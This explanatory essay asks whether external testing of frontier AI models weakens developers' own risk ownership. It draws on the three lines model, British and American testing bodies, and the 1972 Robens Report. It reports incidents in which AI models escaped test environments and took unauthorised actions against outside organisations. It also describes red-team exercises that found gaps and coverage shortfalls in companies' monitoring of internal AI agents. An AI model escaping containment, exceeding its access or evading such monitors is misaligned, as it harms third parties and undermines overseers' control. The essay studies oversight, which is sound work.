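# Whether external AI testing crowds out frontier developers' internal ownership of risk

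## Who tests frontier AI and what owning the risk means

Frontier developers are companies that build AI models at or near the limit of current capability, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. External testing is any assessment of their models or safety practices by people they do not employ, such as staff at government institutes, independent evaluators or auditors. This testing has grown quickly since late 2023, and in 2026 a few outside evaluators began working inside the companies.

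A developer owns the risk of a model when its own staff find, judge and reduce the dangers, and named people in the company answer for the result. External testing could support this, since staff who expect an expert to review their work have a reason to do it well. But a team that knows a government institute will test the model may test it less thoroughly itself, and an executive may treat a report with few findings as permission to release. When outside checking reduces a firm's own effort on risk, or its sense of responsibility, the effect is usually called crowding out.

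Security incidents in the summer of 2026 made the question pressing. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and a similar case at Meta became public in August. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) connects the incidents to weak monitoring and containment inside the companies, which outsiders had hardly examined. Most external tests had covered only the model, through a remote interface, shortly before release. Developers had to manage everything else themselves, so if external testing makes them less careful, it may do so in areas that nobody else checks.

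### The three lines model and the outside tester

Banks, airlines and many other firms use the three lines model to decide who in the company is responsible for which parts of risk management. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) explains how AI companies could adopt the model, using the version the Institute of Internal Auditors published in 2020 as a starting point.

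Suppose a developer has trained a model that may know enough biology to help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. The first line is the people who build the product and manage its risks day to day, here the research lead and the team that trained the model. They test its knowledge of biology, train it to refuse dangerous requests and decide whether customers may use it only through a controlled interface. The second line gives the builders expert support and challenges their work. A risk team would read the biology results and object if the testers had not tried hard enough to draw the ability out. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the board of directors. A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it does when a model has them. Without testing the model themselves, the auditors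 would check whether the research team ran every test promised in the framework and whether anyone acted on the risk team's objections.

The Institute's scheme classes outside testers as external assurance providers, separate from the three lines. Like internal audit, they give the board an independent view, while management remains responsible for dealing with the risk. In Schuett's mapping, ultimate responsibility lies with the executives in charge of product development or research.

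Frontier AI testing fits this picture badly in one respect, because the outside tester's work overlaps with the developer's. A financial auditor examines a bank's books but doesn't make its loans. A government institute that tests a model for hacking skills does the same kind of work as the developer's research team, on the same model and often in the same weeks. Presumably, a developer finds it easier to leave a task to an outsider who is already doing very similar work.

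Critics of the three lines model have long suspected a similar problem between departments of one firm. Schuett quotes two scholars of the model, Davies and Zhivitskaya, who complain that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Arndorfer and Minto, by contrast, proposed in 2015 that financial firms count supervisors and external auditors as a fourth line, in close contact with internal audit. In one survey of internal auditors across 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed the model, but Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk and, as of 2022, no public sign that the big technology companies or the AI laboratories had adopted it.

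### Four kinds of external testing

The term "third-party testing" covers arrangements that differ considerably in what the outside tester can see and what they can do about a bad finding.

| Kind | What the outsider sees | What the outsider can do with a bad finding |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment test | The model, usually through a remote interface, shortly before release | Tell the developer, and publish if the agreement allows |
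| Review of a risk report | The developer's written case that its risks are acceptable, with the evidence it chooses to supply | Disagree, usually in public |
| Audit | Records, procedures and staff, for comparison with a set standard | Withhold a clean opinion |
| Embedded assessment | Internal systems, staff and documents, with access close to an employee's | Report to managers, the board or a government, depending on the terms |

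Pre-deployment tests are short. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described its approach in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025. A light round of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including the write-up. Surprising results lead to a standard round with manual attacks, and large jumps in capability lead to a deep round that takes several weeks. Some developers give testers versions of a model without its safeguards so that they can measure the model's underlying ability. This access does not show testers how the developer itself uses the model: the tasks staff give it, the systems it is allowed to access, and who reads the alarms.

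A reviewer of a risk report examines the developer's argument instead of the model, and checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. This kind of review shares a weakness that Schuett mentions for risk teams within a firm, who may not realise that they see only what the builders choose to show them.

Auditors need a standard to check against. If that standard is the developer's own safety framework, a company with an undemanding framework can pass an audit even when the auditor makes no mistakes. Some rules now require outside audits or evaluations. Illinois has legislated for a yearly compliance audit, and the EU's code of practice calls for independent external evaluators. But most external testing of frontier models still depends on developers agreeing to it.

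Embedded assessments are the newest kind. METR, an independent evaluator, piloted the first at Anthropic in March 2026 and worked inside OpenAI that summer with another group, Redwood Research. An embedded evaluator can interview the engineers, investigate unexpected results and test a fix under working conditions. But wide access does not give the evaluator authority. According to Charnock and colleagues, an embedded evaluator might take a serious finding to a senior safety employee, the board or a government body, or might have no set place to take it if nobody has agreed a procedure. An exit clause could let the developer withdraw before the findings come out. They advise each developer to make one senior employee formally accountable for the response and to send serious or unresolved concerns to the board.

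### The position in December 2026

None of these roles includes the power to stop a release, and neither the British nor the American testing body gets that power from elsewhere. AISI, which dates from November 2023, works by consent. In October 2025 the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that it tests models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with developers and had tested more than 30 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

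In the same early essay, AISI judged the science "too nascent" for independent tests to serve as certification, meaning a confident assurance that a system is safe, and presented its tests as a complement to the developer's own. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, one peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, and that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release anyway. The peer asked for a statutory power to delay such launches. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch, according to the record that Westminster Brief publishes as *Artificial Intelligence*.

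The British arrangement may not last. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, called for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, MLex reported in *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In August Narayan told Reuters' Sandle that Britain would consider regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public. In October the government tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems, Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that British law still lacked statutory access to models and a power to stop.

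AISI's American counterpart is CAISSI, a small centre in the Commerce Department that was called CAISI until autumn 2026. Its remit includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations, chiefly of cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It is also meant to be industry's main contact in government and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. By May 2026 it had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and had renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

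In June, administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that by November the centre had no permanent leader and was still not publishing, and that officials had asked it to report informally to a White House office. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

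Part of the American effort has moved to the security agencies. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It requires agencies to build a classified process for measuring AI models' ability to carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no mandatory licence or clearance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside validation.

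Officials finished the framework for this access by their August deadline, and participation is voluntary for the laboratories, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The leading companies agreed to it at a White House meeting on 4 August, but the administration had no plan to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirms that the text was still unpublished on 10 September. Outsiders know about its contents from people close to the talks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the framework covers closed models and that officials want them as close to launch-ready as possible, which would leave little time to change anything.

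The developer's own employees would reportedly have limited access to the model during the review. If so, safety staff might lose time with the model during the weeks when the government is testing it, and the rule would reduce internal work regardless of anyone's attitude toward owning the risk. It is unclear from the accounts whether safety staff would be exempt.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

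- internal controls on each model during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the faults
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of them

The arrangement closely resembles the three lines model, though the checking team looks more like internal audit than like a risk team that argues with the builders before a decision. On paper, the outside evaluator adds to internal ownership and does not replace it. But the Accord creates no new legal requirement. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Trump as calling it "morally binding" and his adviser David Sacks as writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance, according to ABC News.

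### Three forms of crowding out

"Crowding out" can describe quite different changes in a company, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The simplest form of crowding out is a drop in effort. A developer hires fewer risk staff, runs fewer or shallower tests, or fixes fewer of the faults it finds, because outsiders will test the model anyway. Researchers could detect the drop by tracking budgets, staff numbers, computing power for safety work and the number of internal tests per model. They would need to compare these with the growth of the company and of its models' abilities, since a safety team that stays the same size while the rest of the firm triples has become a smaller share of the firm.

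Comparing a developer's internal effort across subjects would be more informative than measuring the total. Government testers concentrate on subjects such as cyber and biological misuse, and outsiders have rarely examined how a company monitors its own AI agents. If external testing crowds out internal effort, that effort should fall in the subjects outsiders test, relative to those they don't, from about the time the testing starts. A fall in every subject at once would suggest another cause, perhaps a race to release or cheaper automated tests. Some falls are also harmless. A developer might drop a cyber test because AISI runs a better one and move the staff to agent monitoring, which leaves its total effort unchanged.

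A company can also spend as much as ever but stop too early, because it treats an external pass as sufficient for release. Doubts inside the company then no longer affect the decision. Strictly speaking, no such pass exists, since AISI has disclaimed certification and the NSA's designation is a judgement of how capable a model is at cyber operations, not of whether it is safe to sell. The developer has to infer a pass from a report that contains nothing alarming.

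Several things would give this away:

- release documents that cite an outside test at the point where the company's own argument ought to stand
- safeguards that improve up to the level the tester probes and no further
- launch dates that follow the end of the test period whatever questions the internal teams still have open

If a developer held a model back because of its own findings after outside testers had reported nothing serious, that would be evidence against crowding out. The launch the peer complained about in the Lords is not an example of this form of crowding out. If the peer's account is right, Anthropic launched despite an outside finding, so it was not relying on the tester's judgment.

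In the last form of crowding out, no one inside the company is held responsible for the decision to release, even if staff work as hard as before and nobody mistakes a test for a clearance. Signs of this would include a release that no named executive approved, safety concerns that go to the outside tester but never reach the board, and, after an accident, a company and a tester that each blame the other. Evidence against it would include a named officer who signs the decision, gives reasons and can lose the job over it.

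In the Meta incident, Nolan reported that Irregular, an outside company, had misconfigured the environment for a cybersecurity test, and that Meta's model got onto the internet and into a third company's systems. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during tests in which AISI had deliberately given models internet access and switched off key cyber safeguards. In both cases, a developer had built the model and an outside organisation helped set the test conditions. Unless the two agree beforehand who is responsible for what, each can plausibly think the other is responsible.

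## The case that outside checks make firms careless

British officials worried about this kind of confusion long before AI testing. In 1970 the government appointed a committee to review safety at work. *Safety and Health at Work* (Cmnd 5034), the committee's 1972 report, concluded that detailed rules and visiting inspectors had encouraged employers and workers to leave safety to the state. It is better known as the Robens Report, after the committee's chairman, Lord Robens, a former trade union official and Minister of Labour who had run the nationalised coal industry.

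The argument still has followers in other fields. In *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*, the Australian lawyer Payne (2018) sent the whole report to a Queensland parliamentary inquiry into unpaid wages to support the view that monitoring alone would not make employers pay.

### Inspection and apathy

About 1,000 people a year were dying at work in Britain, and half a million were injured. Nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations covered matters such as machine guards, lighting and ventilation, and in England seven inspectorates enforced them. The largest, the Factory Inspectorate, had just over 700 inspectors for about 400,000 premises and aimed to inspect each factory at least once every four years. Its inspectors said they found several breaches at almost every workplace they visited, but in 1970 they made about 300,000 visits and prosecuted fewer than 3,000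 offences. The average fine under the Factories Act was £40.

The committee wrote that "the most important single reason for accidents at work is apathy". It reasoned that serious accidents are too rare in any one person's working life for people to learn to be careful from experience, so something else has to keep their minds on safety. It argued that a great mass of detailed law does the opposite, because people come to see safety as a set of rules that outsiders write and enforce. Some witnesses said that more frequent inspections would improve standards, which the committee took as a symptom of the problem. It thought the system encouraged "rather too much reliance on state regulation" and too little personal responsibility.

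The rules also covered only a small part of the danger. In 1966 factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months and recorded 270 reportable accidents, only 50 of which involved a clear breach of regulations. Most of the accidents had to do with working habits, untidy sites and human error. If managers equate safety with what the inspector checks, and the inspector checks mainly guards and lighting, a clean inspection leaves most of the danger in place and gives managers a reason to stop looking for it.

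### General duties and the 1974 Act

The committee wanted the main responsibility to rest with "those who create the risks and those who work with them". It proposed a single Act that would require every employer to provide safe premises, safe equipment and a safe system of work, with trained staff and proper supervision. These general duties would apply whether or not a specific regulation covered the danger, and codes of practice would replace many of the detailed regulations. All but the smallest employers would have to put their safety policy in writing, much as AI developers now publish safety frameworks.

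Robens and his colleagues wanted to keep inspection but change it. They thought routine visits were usually brief, superficial and unproductive, and they wanted inspectors to concentrate on serious problems and to try audits in depth. They also wanted to let inspectors order an employer to fix a fault by a set date, or stop the use of a dangerous machine, without going to court first. Courts would be able to impose much higher fines on the worst offenders.

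Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act in July 1974 with support from both main parties. It obliges employers to ensure the safety of their workers, so far as is reasonably practicable, and to avoid endangering other people through their business. *Accidents and Apathy*, by the historian Sirrs, reports that some 8 million workers had previously had no statutory protection, and the Act covered almost all of them. A new commission, with seats for employers and unions, developed policy, and the Health and Safety Executive took over enforcement.

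### The evidence for apathy

The committee received written submissions from 183 organisations and individuals and visited workplaces in Britain and abroad, but it never measured apathy or compared firms that inspectors visited often with firms they seldom visited. The construction survey shows that regulations did not address most causes of accidents, but not that regulations made anyone careless. The committee attributed apathy to accidents being too rare to learn from, an explanation that would apply even in a country without inspectors.

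Sirrs reports that in 1961 the chief inspector of factories, T. W. McCullough, complained that many employers seemed to rely on his inspectors to deal with their safety problems. The Robens Report also warned that when the law obliges a firm to appoint a safety officer, others there may act as though they have less responsibility. This is the closest the report comes to an observed case of crowding out, but a safety officer is an employee rather than an outside inspector, and the committee gave no figures.

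Sirrs found in the committee's archives that much of the argument came from people who already believed it. Robens had written in a 1970 book that the need for inspectors would virtually disappear once managers recognised the importance of safety. The Factory Inspectorate told the committee that a mass of restrictive law might inhibit firms from regulating themselves, and that more prosecutions could do harm. According to Sirrs, the committee accepted these views with little scrutiny. By January 1971, seven months after its first meeting, it had already decided that there were limits to what legislation could achieve.

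The Trades Union Congress (TUC) disagreed, telling the committee that Britain needed more inspectors, higher fines and better enforcement of the specific laws it had. The committee's figures fit the TUC's explanation at least as well as the committee's own. A firm that might see an inspector once in four years, and would pay about £40 if convicted, could neglect safety simply because neglect was cheap, in which case the carelessness came from too little outside checking.

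Other facts also count against the committee's account. Detailed regulations on power presses, which often cut off workers' fingers or hands, came into force in 1965, and reported accidents at these machines fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971. The committee itself called this strong prima facie evidence that regulation could work. Inspectors visited some coal mines every week, yet the coal industry had a relatively well-developed approach to safety, and miners' representatives carried out more than 5,500 inspections of their own in 1970. If frequent inspection bred apathy, it should have done so in mining. The comparison is loose, since mining is dangerous enough to prompt both frequent inspection and safety work by the industry itself. The industry's record also included the Aberfan disaster of 1966, when a colliery tip collapsed and killed 144 people.

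Joint safety committees are perhaps the best test, because they show what firms did when outsiders left the choice to them. From 1956 the government urged firms to set up these committees of managers and workers voluntarily, but a 1964 survey found that the largest firms had fewer of them than before. In 1966 the Ministry of Labour threatened to make them compulsory, and the number of factories with a committee rose from 5,826 to more than 9,400 in three years. Beaumont and Leopold's *A failure of voluntarism* (1982) treats the voluntary campaign as a failure that led to legislation. Setting up a committee is easier than making a factory safe, but in this case firms did more to organise safety internally when they faced the prospect of outside compulsion.

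### The early critics

The sociologists Theo Nichols and Pete Armstrong attacked the Robens report in their 1973 pamphlet *Safety or Profit*. According to a review in *International Socialism*, they argued that apathy does not really explain accidents, and that the committee arrived at that explanation by denying the basic conflict of interest between workers and employers. Patrick Kinnersly, who wrote a handbook on workplace hazards the same year, called the idea of a shared interest in safety "a dangerous myth". A. D. Woolf titled his *Industrial Law Journal* article "Robens Report—The Wrong Approach", and Sirrs places it in the same line of criticism. In the Commons, the Labour MP Neil Kinnock mocked the committee for believing that less law would mean more safety.

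Some later critics accused the committee of blaming workers for their own injuries. This is only partly fair, since the committee held managers at least as responsible and expected directors to set the example. The point about conflicting interests is harder to answer, because if managers cut corners to raise production and save money, they will probably cut more when outsiders check less. The two explanations can both be true, since a manager under pressure to produce may find it convenient to believe that the inspector is taking care of safety. The committee did not try to find out how much of the carelessness each explained.

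### Why fewer deaths did not prove Robens right

History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens* notes that accidents and ill health at work have declined since the report. That decline doesn't show that the 1974 Act worked, because deaths were already falling under the old system. The death rate in factories fell by about three quarters, from an average of 17.5 per 100,000 workers a year in the first decade of the twentieth century to 4.5 in the 1960s, while regulation and inspection grew.

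The committee feared that this progress had stalled, and pointed to a rise in reported accidents in the early 1960s. But a government survey in 1962 found that firms were reporting fewer than 60% of the accidents they should have, so better reporting may account for some of the rise. The committee saw no clear trend in deaths over the decade.

The committee also attributed part of the long decline to better technology, better medical care and rising expectations, none of which had much to do with how safety was regulated. After 1974 Britain lost much of its manufacturing, which moved many people out of dangerous jobs.

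Even if the Act saved lives, it changed too many things at once to be evidence that lighter outside control made employers more careful. It gave employers general duties and relied more on codes of practice, as Robens wanted, but it also protected millions more workers and gave inspectors stronger powers. The national death rate can't support the claim about apathy. Researchers would need to show that employers did more for safety where detailed rules had shrunk than where they had stayed the same.

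### The argument applied to AI

Few people, if any, have argued outright that external testing makes AI developers careless. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, comes closest. METR objected that developers' safety frameworks and outside evaluators, including METR, focused on pre-release tests, although a model can cause harm before it is released. Someone might steal it, an employee might misuse it, or it might act against the company's intentions while staff use it internally. METR wanted earlier tests, better internal monitoring and more disclosure. It criticised the timing and scope of the tests but did not claim that developers did less because outsiders were testing. It also said that developers should keep testing before release.

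Adapted to frontier AI, Robens's argument would run like this:

1. Outside testers examine some of the same risks as the developer's own staff. *Established for subjects such as cyber and biological misuse.*
2. The developer's staff or executives come to see those risks as the testers' business. *Needs evidence.*
3. They therefore test less, fix less or stop sooner than they would have done without the testers. *Needs evidence.*
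4. They do not put the time they save into other risk work. *Needs evidence.*
5. The outside tests miss dangers that the lost internal work would have caught. *Plausible, since most outside tests are short and cover only the model, but needs evidence.*
6. The loss is greater than the benefit of whatever the outside testers find. *Needs evidence.*

If all of this holds, external testing makes the public less safe. If only the last step fails, developers have become more careless but the public is still safer, because the testers find more problems than the developers' staff have stopped finding.

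Robens gave testimony about attitudes but almost nothing about effort, so evidence for the middle step of the argument, that outside checks reduce effort, has to come from elsewhere. Experiments on shared checking can show whether people try less when someone else will check the same work. The history of banks before 2008, and of TEPCO, the company that ran the Fukushima nuclear plant, can show whether firms settle for what a regulator requires.

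Some of Robens's reasoning applies even better to AI developers than to factories. He thought serious accidents were too rare for people to learn from, and nobody at a frontier developer has lived through an AI catastrophe. A factory inspector knew less about the daily work than the people who did it, and a tester who sees a model for two weeks knows less about it than its developers. Technology also changed faster than the rules. In 1972 the statute book still had regulations from 1903 on cutting files by hand, and AI changes much faster than factories did.

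Robens's complaint about too much law does not apply to frontier AI. A factory manager in 1970 could easily have believed that safety meant obeying hundreds of regulations. Frontier developers face few detailed rules, so if they have come to rely on outsiders, too much law is not the reason. His practical objection to close inspection is also much weaker for AI, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, whereas some 700 inspectors could not keep watch over 400,000 workplaces.

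The committee's trust in self-regulation also had limits. It trusted firms partly because it believed employers and workers had a natural common interest in safety, but most of the people a frontier model might harm are neither the developer nor its employees. For explosions and other large-scale hazards to the public, the committee recommended special controls and a dedicated unit of inspectors. A model that could help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen more dangerous is more like those hazards than like a badly guarded machine, so a follower of Robens could consistently want stronger outside checks on AI.

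## The case that outside checks strengthen internal risk work

People who favour external testing mostly expect the opposite of what Robens feared. They think a developer takes more care over its own risks when outsiders examine them, and they give four main reasons:

- Outsiders find faults that the developer's staff missed, and the staff then have to fix them.
- A missed fault costs the developer more if someone outside may find and report it.
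- Risk staff who want to delay a release can use an outside finding against colleagues who want to launch.
- Internal teams learn testing methods from outsiders and go on using them.

If these effects are strong enough, external and internal work are complements, meaning more of one leads to more of the other. If Robens was right, they are substitutes, and more of one reduces the other.

### How a check might raise effort

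Developers mostly describe outside testing as a way to catch faults they missed. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against "blind spots" as one purpose of outside assessments. Engineers tend to test a safeguard against the attacks they had in mind when designing it, while someone who did not build it is more likely to try others.

A hidden weakness does a developer little harm until somebody exploits it. But if an external tester might find it next month and tell the board or the public, the developer has a reason to look for it now. Researchers have tested this kind of deterrence with randomly assigned workplace inspections, but there seems to be no comparable trial with AI developers.

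*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims. It also calls for governments to include audits in their purchasing rules and to require explicit insurance for AI risks from frontier developers that sell to them. A developer with a poor audit might then pay more for insurance or lose a government contract.

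A risk team that objects to a launch is asking colleagues to delay something they want to sell. Managers may find it harder to dismiss an outsider's objection as the safety department's usual caution. Brundage and colleagues recommend that boards and executives receive the full audit report even when the public gets only a summary. Charnock and colleagues add that employees may tell evaluators on site about concerns they have never raised with management. The evaluator could then take those concerns to the board, which would otherwise not have heard them.

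Developers and outside testers can learn testing methods from each other. For example, an outside expert may show a developer's staff a better way to measure biological risk. Developers also try to shape how outsiders test. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* refers to a shared playbook on what evaluators should disclose, including the tools a model had and how the testers drew out its abilities.

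### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, sorts third-party assessments by the function they serve for the developer: confirmation, robustness or supplementation. These functions probably affect internal effort quite differently.

In confirmation, outsiders check work the developer has already done. They may rerun its tests, ask whether a biology test measures dangerous ability or just general scientific knowledge, or check whether the results support the conclusion that the model is safe enough. The developer can't leave the original work to outsiders, because they have nothing to confirm until its own staff have done it. The developer also has to keep good records, since nobody can repeat a test without the exact prompts and scoring rules.

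METR has done several reviews of this kind. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. To answer that criticism, the company has to gather more evidence or admit that it is less certain, rather than make a quick technical fix.

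Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a different part of the August edition in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Because the two reviews covered different subjects, comparing them can't show whether Anthropic's internal work improved between February and August.

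Robustness assessments use methods that the developer has not used. An outside group may bring its own tests, or attack the safeguards as a criminal would. The Forum notes that confidence in a model's safety grows when several groups reach the same conclusion by different methods, and that a newly discovered risk can lead a developer to revise its strategy. Outside testing could therefore create work for the internal team if it finds an unexpected problem, but give managers a reason to stop testing if the result is reassuring.

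Supplementation means that outsiders do work the developer lacks the expertise or staff to do. They might design a test of laboratory skills that nobody at the company could, or help when several models need testing at once.

The Forum writes that third-party assessments "can complement – but do not replace – internal safety processes". This statement of its members' intent is weak evidence of what they do when a launch date is close and an outside team has offered to run the tests.

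Brundage and colleagues focus more on how much an auditor can verify, and define four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word and examines the whole organisation, including its security and how it makes safety decisions. At the top level, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level and want the leading developers to reach the second soon. The upper two are not yet feasible.

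An audit of the whole organisation should be harder to satisfy with a burst of work on one model before release. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, which would stop a company from relying on an outdated audit. But they worry that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise", and they propose a body that would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Their main argument is that users, insurers and governments need someone other than the company to check its claims, which would be true even if audits had no effect on internal effort.

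### Outside findings that led to repairs

Several outside tests have led frontier developers to make quick repairs. In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new weaknesses that could have let a skilled attacker take over a session and impersonate the user on other sites. Its demonstration attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

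AISI worked with OpenAI for longer. From May 2025 it tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, with access to unreleased prototypes and to models with some guardrails removed. The two teams met about once a week. AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. The reports led to product changes, better enforcement of OpenAI's rules, and further training of the classifiers that flag dangerous requests. AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger by the end.

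OpenAI also used AISI's successful attacks to measure how well its own monitoring worked. This is the best example here of a company gaining a method from outside testing, because OpenAI could repeat the measurement after AISI had finished. The collaboration prompted internal work but also required some, since OpenAI had to build special configurations for the testers.

Anthropic made repairs too. NIST (2025), the agency that houses CAISI, wrote that both companies had made concrete security improvements because of the centre's research and evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute also described helping both find and fix vulnerabilities. All these accounts come from organisations that took part and had reason to present the work as a success. Still, OpenAI had little to gain from inventing flaws in its own product, so the repairs are probably real.

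In the March 2026 pilot at Anthropic, a METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in some of the systems the company uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, though METR judged that none of them severely undermined Anthropic's major claims about risk. Anthropic had patched some by the time METR published. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called one flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an ordinary remote test of the model would almost certainly not have revealed it. Anthropic's own engineers, who had that knowledge, had also missed it.

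METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's equivalent system from 21 July to 11 August, as described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026). Rein and Kaufman could read the company's code and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found several weaknesses. They also found that, when the exercise began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. They gave OpenAI's researchers and security staff a 61-page report.

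*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimates of how much agent activity OpenAI's monitoring system could check. The system could check 99.2% of the internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but between 75% and 94% of the stronger models' traffic on another channel that agents used. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but Cross notes that the evaluators have not verified this.

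In October OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Rein and Kaufman's exercise may have contributed to what looks like a large and lasting increase in internal work, but OpenAI was already changing its monitoring when they began, and they did not evaluate those changes. Their first day was also the day OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and it would probably have extended its monitoring after that incident anyway. The evaluators may have shown OpenAI where to start or persuaded it to go further, but nobody outside the company can tell how much they added.

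Anthropic's response to the same incident shows that a scare can prompt substantial internal work without any outside test. Anthropic explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that OpenAI's disclosure led it to review the records of its own cybersecurity tests. The review uncovered the three break-ins by Anthropic's models.

On 4 August, AISI reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5. At the end of that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes the company had made since the incidents. It attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models, including a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. AISI's report may have contributed to the changes, but an internal review and a rival's public embarrassment also contributed.

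### Evaluators inside the companies

The summer's incidents also led to more ambitious promises. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised outsiders "employee-like access". By the end of November both companies had started programmes, on quite different terms.

| Company | Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
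|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks from Anthropic's models | Six people with employee-like access |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Many details still open in September |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with limited access |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
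| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets the priorities within agreed limits |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, unpaid |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything that bears on safety, so it lets evaluators see confidential material and publish conclusions about the risks. The METR team has company equipment and workspace, and its access to internal tools is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team (Akinai, 2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to remove some sensitive information (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal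 AI Tools*, 2026, which also mentions the equipment). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group.

One example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators were free to publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The report still prompted calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

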